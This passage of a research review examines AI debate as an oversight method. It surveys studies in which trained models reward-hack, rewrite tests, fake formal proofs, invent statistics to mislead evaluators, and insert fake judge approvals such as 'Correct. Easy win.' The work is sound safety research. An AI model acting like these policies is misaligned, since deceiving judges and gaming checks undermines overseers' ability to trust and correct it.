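Reinforcement learning can also amplify a starting rate that looks negligible. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles that they could pass by rewriting the test instead of solving the puzzle. Two learned to cheat without first being trained on examples of cheating. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on data in which about 1.2% of the examples involved cheating. These models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but some were exploiting the test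 within 100 steps, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. One model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, never learned to cheat.

More capable models may start with higher rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in their tasks. Six models did so in 0% to 0.9% of standard tasks and 1.2% to 4.1% of harder versions. The rates on the harder versions are above 0.8%, but they combine many kinds of exploit. Taking a shortcut with a software tool is also much simpler than building an obfuscated argument.

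The rules of a debate could raise the rate further. A proposer assigned a false answer has to argue for it, and may have no sound argument. Human debaters in this position found obfuscated arguments without being trained by reward. Such a proposer would meet the threshold by producing one obfuscated argument in 120 attempts.

### Learning an exploit in stages

A more serious objection is that training may build an obfuscated argument gradually, without finding a complete one by chance. The 14 patterns were short, and each appeared either whole or not at all. A long argument has parts, so a policy might earn some reward for an early version and then improve it.

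Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showed how much difference partial reward can make. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language. It initially could not solve them even with 128 attempts at each, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. They then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed, which lifted its success rate slightly above zero. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The exposure of a correct solution, measured on the original model, would have been close to zero.

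Easier problems can serve the same purpose. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that initially earned no reward on a task learned it after training on a mixture that included simpler versions. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account for tasks that chain many simple steps. A policy that starts out nearly random gets almost no learning signal from long problems, but training on shorter ones can make the long ones learnable. Progress is steady when problem length increases gradually, while large gaps in length produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

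Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments, in which each layer doubles the number of assertions, looks like a task of this kind. A policy might learn to add one layer, win slightly more often, and then learn to add another. Something similar may have happened during the development of the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026). An agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge until the developers added a check on style. However, a critic could have pointed out that the code did not belong there.

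Whether a debater could work up to longer arguments in this way depends on the critic. If an argument has only two or four assertions, a judge may be able to check them all, and a critic may be able to say which is false. Short versions would then lose, and training would not push the policy toward longer ones. If the critic is weak at first, short versions may win for a while, and the proposer could then lengthen its arguments as the critic improves. The single-player baseline has no critic to point out the false assertion in the early versions. None of these experiments trained a proposer and a critic on arguments of increasing length, so they do not show which outcome is more likely.

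The refusal strategy that Liu and colleagues observed took 700 to 1,000 steps to take off, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on exposure at the start. The complete strategy was presumably too rare to show up in a sample from the original policy. But their judges gave graded scores rather than just accepting or rejecting, so each part of the strategy could have earned a little extra reward before the policy combined them. Liu and colleagues did not report when the parts first appeared, and a lucky discovery late in training could have produced the same curve.

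A debate judge that outputs the probability that each side is right would also provide graded rewards. A judge that only picks a winner would provide fewer intermediate reward values, but the policy could still learn from differences in how often arguments win.

Developers would therefore need to repeat the measurement during training. Even the current rate of exploitation can be a poor predictor of the later rate, according to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which used probes to test whether a model had internalized a flawed reward. Models that scored high on the probes but exploited the flaw less than 5% of the time exploited it 37% of the time 20 steps later. Models that scored low on the probes but already exploited it 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

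Obfuscated arguments would be difficult even to count. A simple program can recognize "{", but experimenters could identify an obfuscated argument only by testing whether a critic of similar ability can find its flaw. If none of 4,000 sampled arguments were obfuscated, the true rate would probably be below 0.075%, about a tenth of the rate the estimate requires.

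## Policies that learn to mislead human evaluators

Obfuscated arguments are hard to count, but researchers have measured something related, whether training makes a policy's mistakes harder to find. The best-known experiments, from 2024, used human evaluators working under time limits. For debate, it matters whether an opponent as able as the policy would also have missed the mistakes that a hurried person or a small learned judge missed.

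### More approval for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward stands in for human ratings. One task used questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset.

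Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy against two reward models in separate runs. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

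Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The results, in per cent, were:

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
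|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The overall share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 points, while true accuracy barely changed. On the reading questions, evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

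Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators cannot explain it either, because the error rate went up for at least 71% of evaluators in each setting. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise was not due to reduced effort.

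As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on ground truth. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that errors in the original rewards caused the larger rise. On the reading task, though, the rate also rose less because the policy was rewarded only for its choice of answer. It had no incentive to improve its arguments, which often left evaluators unsure.

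### Invented statistics and tangled programs

The reading policy invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about free access to research journals, the policy made up figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The policy's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

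The trained coding policy wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators found the code hard to follow and relied on tests instead. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One evaluator ran four tests, saw the program pass them all and was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem.

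A program like this fails nearly three-quarters of the tests in the full set, so two tests drawn at random would both miss the error only about 7% of the time. The evaluator missed it because the policy had learned to pass the kind of easy test that people write. A critic could refute the program with a single input on which it fails, without finding the faulty line, and the judge could run the program to confirm the failure. A critic facing an obfuscated argument has no similar way to refute it without finding the flawed step.

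Evaluators also had only three minutes for the reading task, enough to read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage at an ordinary speed. A critic could use a text search to show that a quotation was invented, but a search would not reveal the subtler errors about cause and effect in some of the trained policy's arguments. The correct answers in QuALITY come from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could still tell that the conclusions were wrong.

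### How realistic was the reward?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from serious bugs in the training setup. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the passage during training. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

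The policy could not see much of the passage either, because the code cut off everything after roughly the first 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that they did not in 86% to 88% of cases. When they reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

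They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the reward model and the policy the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. Changing the model or prompt was enough by itself to remove the sign of reward hacking, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

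Wen and colleagues replied that they left the gaps deliberately, so that their reward models would imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also said that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole passage either, that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never prompted or trained the policy to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these choices, and that the judges in the earlier experiments had other ways to check an argument.

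The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading policies, since a developer would normally let the policy read the text it must answer questions about. It does not overturn the measurements of human judgment, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code.

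The disputed reward makes the experiment a severe version of debate's single-player baseline. A judge who cannot see the passage depends on what the debaters say about it, and without a critic, nobody quotes the lines that contradict an invented claim. The experiment is a poor model of obfuscation, though. In obfuscation both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but this policy usually lacked the information to know whether its answer was right.

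### A game with a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a policy deceptive on purpose, unlike Wen and colleagues, to train a judge to catch it. They wanted to produce solutions that people can easily check, a property they call legibility. The policy, or prover, was a GPT-4-family model that solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles. The helpful prover tried to convince a smaller learned judge of correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tried to convince it of wrong ones. A prompt told the sneaky prover to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out.

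Each round began with a newly trained judge. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then froze the judge and trained the prover against it. They took the judge's score for each solution and subtracted the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If v is the result, the reward was:

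- v, if v was positive and the solution suited the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one);
- −v, if v was positive and the solution did not suit the role;
- −1, if v was zero or negative.

A sneaky prover therefore lost reward when its convincing solution was correct. Calculating this reward requires ground truth, which debate is supposed to work without.

Ideally, the helpful prover would give only correct solutions, the judge would accept them, and no prover could get the judge to accept a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues proved that this outcome is possible exactly when the game has a certain kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the judge commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither gains by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, so it doesn't settle how close training can bring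 real models to this outcome.

Kirchner and colleagues attacked the judges with newly trained sneaky provers and with provers rewarded only for a high score. After the first round, a judge trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A judge trained with a thousandth remained exploitable for several rounds, although exploits took longer to find. Training became unstable when the judge used only a ten-thousandth.

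A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a judge similar to itself. If so, using a copy of the debaters as the judge carries a risk that comparing their abilities would not reveal.

### Smaller flaws that a strong model still found

The wrong solutions that fooled the judge early on were often absurd. One answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". Two rounds later, the sneaky prover calculated the cost of painting three rooms and made only one mistake. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its total included four gallons of paint when three would have been enough.

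Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of each solution. Over the rounds, the average rating of the wrong solutions rose, but the rating of their worst portion stayed very low. The flaws took up less of each solution, and GPT-4 could still detect them.

This is the closest either 2024 paper comes to measuring flaw location. Like obfuscated arguments, the wrong solutions had come to contain few bad steps, but a capable critic could still find them. In a solution of five or six lines, a critic can redo every calculation. The sneaky prover could probably have named the flaw too, since its prompt told it to include one.

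The evidence about people is less certain. In the main study, 75 contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Their almost 16,000 judgments became faster and more accurate over the rounds. Only a pilot study, with ten people and a one-minute limit, tested the sneaky prover's solutions. Participants judged these fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds.

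Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed because the ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have made later solutions easier to judge, hiding part of any real decline, while fatigue could have caused a decline by itself. Even if the decline was real, it shows only what people miss when they have a minute to judge a solution.

A separate result suggests that errors can become harder to find even when training doesn't reward deception. When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to reach correct answers, it became more accurate than the helpful prover but began solving each problem in several ways at once. Its writing eventually became almost unintelligible, and contractors judged it more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions were readable but less accurate, a tradeoff the paper calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility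 Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this tradeoff by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

### Long proofs that graders accept

Researchers now have models write complete proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one false step can undermine pages of sound work. Checking only the final answer can miss such a step. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) found in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* that models often reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Many developers therefore use language models to grade the whole proof.

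These graders agree with experts on most proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), automatic and human grades had a correlation of 0.93 on a set of advanced problems, although the grader occasionally missed high-level logical errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which its grader and the experts disagreed strongly. The grader tended to reward technical vocabulary and a polished structure without checking that the method applied. When a proof rested on a false general claim, the grader often treated the error as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

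Both faults would be useful to a policy trained to write convincing false proofs. But the human experts caught the errors, so a good critic probably could too.

Sometimes a model misses the flaws in a proof it wrote itself. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another criticizes it, and the first revises it until the second accepts it. The paper uses the term "cognitive well" for cases where this process settles on a wrong proof that both copies judge to be basically correct. In one earlier system, for 28 of 30 hard problems, the grading copy gave a solution full marks five times in a row. A separate grader with access to a reference solution found that most of these solutions were completely wrong.

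These revisions involved no training, so even a few rounds of feedback can put considerable pressure on a judge. Dang and colleagues traced the earlier system's failure to a loophole in the grader's instructions. They also conjecture that a grader is more likely to miss flaws when they appear in a plausible proof.

Dang and colleagues address this by taking a claim that the proof depends on and giving it to new copies of the model without the rest of the proof. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its negation. If a copy proves the negation, the system has found where the original argument fails. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.7% on the same set of problems, compared with 23.8% for a single attempt. Several other changes contributed to this gain, but Dang and colleagues report that isolating claims reduced the number of wrong proofs accepted.

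A cognitive well therefore looks like obfuscation within the conversation, because a grader as able as the author accepts a false argument. Yet the same model can expose at least some of these flaws when it starts afresh, so experimenters should give a critic a fresh start before concluding that it cannot find a flaw. A fresh start would not work on Barnes and Christiano's examples, where neither debater can settle the separate claims even in isolation.

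The podcast episode *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026) describes a long run in which the AI company MiniMax trained a model to write proofs, with a single language model as the judge. The judge's scores climbed while the proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and more than 80% of them adopted one rigid template. Errors are harder to find in longer proofs, but the added length is not evidence that these proofs contained errors or that a critic would have missed them.

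Training on formal proofs, which a computer checks step by step, can still reward cheating if the surrounding software has gaps. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a policy trained to write proofs in the formal language Lean. The checks allowed the policy to add its own commands and definitions, which it used to produce fake proofs that passed. The developers wrote a stricter program that inspected the structure of each proof and exposed the cheating. They then repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80, which effectively suppressed the behaviour. Ordinary software could find these flaws once people knew what to look for.

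Developers are also training better judges of proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving the judge and the proof-writer, much as Kirchner and colleagues did. As the proofs become harder to check, it uses more computation to label them, so the judge can keep learning without new human labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter judge made it better at rejecting all three common error types in its test set.

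*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. On four of five benchmarks, judges trained on these labels did better than judges trained on human labels. However, the wrong steps were all Claude's mistakes and may cover a narrower range of errors than a judge needs to recognize. Training a policy against such a judge could favour the kinds of error missing from the judge's training examples.

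Researchers could also use step-by-step labels to check whether a fresh copy of the policy correctly identified the first bad step in a false proof. The experiments with timed evaluators could not have measured this, because people who run out of time miss easy flaws as well as ones that are impossible to find.

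## Google DeepMind's debate training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking by training the same policy on competition mathematics with and without one, using the same judge. Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there, but only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

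### One policy in two roles

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The problems, split evenly between training and testing, resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

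In the single-player baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In a debate, a proposer wrote the solution and a critic wrote a critique of it before the judge decided. Some experiments added a third turn in which the proposer replied to the critique. Both debaters could reason before each turn, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

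The judge gave eight independent verdicts each time, and the proposer's reward was the share in its favour. Six favourable verdicts gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a debater that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The reward calculation did not use the correct answers.

A single model played both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each. To train a turn, the software ran the debate once up to that point, then sampled several versions of the turn and continued each to a verdict. Because all the versions followed the same opening, differences in reward came mostly from the turn itself. About half of each batch trained the proposer, and the rest trained the critic.

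Because only the proposer's first answer matters after training, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who makes the strongest case, whether or not it is true. They accept that the critic may lie if the threat of criticism improves the proposer's solutions.

### Measuring the judge's errors

The share of correct verdicts can make a useless judge look good. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is correct 75% of the time, but its verdicts give the policy no reason to prefer right answers. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

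MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and close to 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

Suppose the judge accepts 70 of the 75 right solutions and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.40. After the policy learns to fool it, the judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops only to 75%, but its MCC drops to 0.08.

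The policy's incentive shrinks in the same way. If m is the share of right answers the judge rejects and f is its false-positive rate, a right answer earns on average

1 − m − f

more reward than a wrong one. In the example, this difference falls from 0.33 to 0.03. A proposer can destroy the incentive by raising f, and a critic can destroy it by raising m. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking in both cases.

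### Accuracy with and without a critic

They compared both kinds of training with a policy that they rewarded for matching the correct answers, which gives a rough ceiling:

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 points over the baseline, and the correct answers gained 4.67. Debate therefore recovered

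2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

or 45% of the gap. This figure is less precise than it looks, because the ceiling comes from one run. With a ceiling one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and with a ceiling one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 99.9% that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

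The trend after the peak matters more than the two points. In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy and the MCC fell. In the debates, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and the MCC remained stable for much longer. The table favours the baseline because the researchers used the correct answers to find each run's best moment, which a developer without ground truth could not do. Choosing exactly when to stop training would matter much less with debate.

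Part of this stability might come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Both changes reduce the optimization pressure on the judge, and they report no baseline trained at the lower rate.

Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, since the debate policy learned enough to beat the baseline's best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters were still improving, by matching each one against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic made clear progress for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling through strategies. A late exploit is still possible, because the refusal strategy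 in Liu and colleagues' experiments took 700 steps or more to take off. Kenton and colleagues report progress only as a percentage of each run, so it is unclear whether their debaters trained that long.

### What each policy learned

The baseline policy learned to impersonate the judge or a critic by inserting comments that approved of its own solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

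One of the problems the policy got wrong concerns a secretary who receives nine numbered letters during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. Any of the first seven letters might also remain, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. It then invented notes in which a critic found no flaws and the judge found the logic easy to follow. One note ended, "Correct. Easy win." The actual judge accepted the answer.

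The correct answer is 704. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or already be typed, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding k + 2 over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. A critic could have refuted the policy's answer by describing one order that the answer left out.

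Exploits like impersonation also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded for correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the baseline. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn an exploit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

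With a critic present, the proposer did not use the baseline's exploits late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic could have quoted any impersonation back to the judge, which may be why impersonation did not become a habit. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which exploits debate prevents or why.

The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example over whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

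Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Its usual prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. Another prompt instructed it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Training produced the same behaviour with both prompts because the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

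One published debate shows the critic at its best. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. If one sum is E, the product is E(8 − E). The proposer showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal this value, which gave a minimum of about 15.86. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, although the problem requires three. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was off by less than 1%.

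In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic said the solution mishandled the case where the first term is zero, though the proposer had checked that case and ruled it out. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The judge could solve most of the problems without help, so it could often detect a bluff. Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. It was then unlikely to solve the problems on its own and had to rely more on the debaters.

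The weakened judge was easier to hack in every version of the training. Its MCC fell most in the baseline, less with a critic and least with a critic and a rebuttal, and the three setups ranked in the same order on the policy's accuracy. With the rebuttal, accuracy was almost as high as in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge in preliminary tests. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the stronger judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor judge does slow learning.

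The arguments themselves were less encouraging. When the proposer could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it adopted the same style and accused the critic of dishonesty, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a reply.

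In one example with a rebuttal, the proposer correctly solved an equation, and the critic urged the judge to examine one derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard, restated it and explained what it was for, and the judge accepted the solution. A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to expose an empty objection, which is most useful when the judge can't check the objection without help.

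### Prompts to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome an instruction to deceive. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, plant one subtle error that changed the answer, and write up the result as if it were sincere.

At first the policy followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, often clumsily. In one solution, it ruled out every case it tried and then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. In another, it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Accuracy therefore started much lower than usual, but it rose to a similar peak during training, with or without a critic. The later solutions looked the same as those from a policy with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. After the peak, the policy without a critic began to hack the judge again,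 while debate kept its advantage.

In a test with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict every time. The critic made up arithmetic errors and other flaws, the judge often accepted them, and training did not stop the critic from doing this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects many right answers, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

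These results show that training does not necessarily amplify false arguments that are common at the start. However, Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in training. The proposer had also planted the errors itself, so it could locate them.

### Comparison, numbered steps and fixed critics

Debate uses more compute than the baseline because it needs more training steps and more text per problem. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to help the judge that use less compute than debate, and both did worse than the baseline.

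In one, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, in the hope that a wrong solution would look less convincing next to a right one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment with a judge that compared answers, competition without criticism did not prevent the hacking.

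In the other, the policy had to break its solution into short numbered steps, so the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format drew the policy's effort away from the mathematics. Another possible reason is that the policy still chose all the steps, and nobody directed the judge to the doubtful ones.

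Preliminary debates that allowed a draw did no better than the baseline, and neither did debates with a critic that did not learn. Kenton and colleagues infer that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. However, the group Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimized critic helped about as much as an optimized one, in experiments that selected arguments with best-of-n instead of training the debaters.

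### When the critic hacks the judge

The main qualification to these results is that debate worked only with a limit on the critic's output. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long text by writing longer and longer critiques, and it soon won almost every debate. This bias is common. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance lists it among the known faults of language-model judges.

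As the critic came to dominate, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If a judge accepts 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, being right raises the proposer's expected reward by only a hundredth of the maximum, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues consider some advantage desirable because it forces the proposer to be very convincing.

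The Google DeepMind researchers think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of training with debate, unless the developer restrains the players. They also expect strong optimization to defeat any fixed judge, however intelligent, if nothing counteracts it. In their experiments, a critic counteracted the proposer's hacking, but the critic also needed to be restrained.

Runs with word limits of 50, 100 and 150 had similar training curves and peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues did not report how much higher the limit could go before accuracy collapsed.

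The judge's prompt told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. Despite these instructions, the critic could still sway the weakened judge with invented quotations and capital letters.

A developer could notice the most extreme version of this failure without ground truth, because the critic would win nearly every debate about problems that the policy can usually solve. A milder version would be harder to spot on open-ended tasks, because nobody knows how many debates the critic should win.

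The limit also has a drawback. The critic can reason privately for as long as it likes when searching for flaws, but it has limited room to explain them. A hundred words were enough to explain the mistake about the cubic equation, but a subtle error in a long proof or a large program might need more. Kenton and colleagues worry that a critic without room to explain such an error would fail to persuade the judge.

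### Knowing the verdict and convincing the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether it could have done better, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic alone, on solutions from a frozen proposer, and used the correct answers to set its reward. They did this in two ways:

- In the classification experiment, they rewarded the critic if its own verdict on the solution was correct.
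- In the persuasion experiment, they rewarded the critic if the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument. The critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The critic learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy, including solutions to new problems, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. The two rewards measure different things, so their values are not directly comparable, but the critic clearly had trouble conveying what it had learned to the judge.

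Kenton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The judge may form an opinion of the solution and keep it whatever the critic writes, or its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from. If a judge is correct 60% of the time and gives eight verdicts, chance alone typically moves the reward by about 17 percentage points. A slightly better argument that raised the judge's accuracy to 65% would therefore be hard to detect.

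The judge's task made persuasion even harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even if the critic found a real mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to be sure of the verdict. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which depends on the judge needing to check only one small point.

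The persuasion result could be a sign of obfuscated arguments, since a critic facing one would also know the conclusion was false and fail to convince the judge. The classification experiment cannot rule this out by itself, because it did not test whether the critic could locate the flaw, and a critic can recognize a wrong answer just by solving the problem another way.

But the judge is the more likely obstacle. The solutions were short enough for a critic to check every line, and in the published debates it could find a subtle error when there was one. The persuasion task also included defending right answers, which had no flaw to find. Kenton and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong solutions. If the critic had as much trouble defending right answers as attacking wrong ones, that would be strong evidence against hidden flaws as the cause.

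## Smaller experiments on whether the opponent protects the judge

Three things could have kept the judge's verdicts stable in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The critic learned alongside the proposer, the critic gave the judge a second opinion, and the proposer trained more slowly than the baseline policy. Several smaller experiments from 2026 help separate these explanations.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

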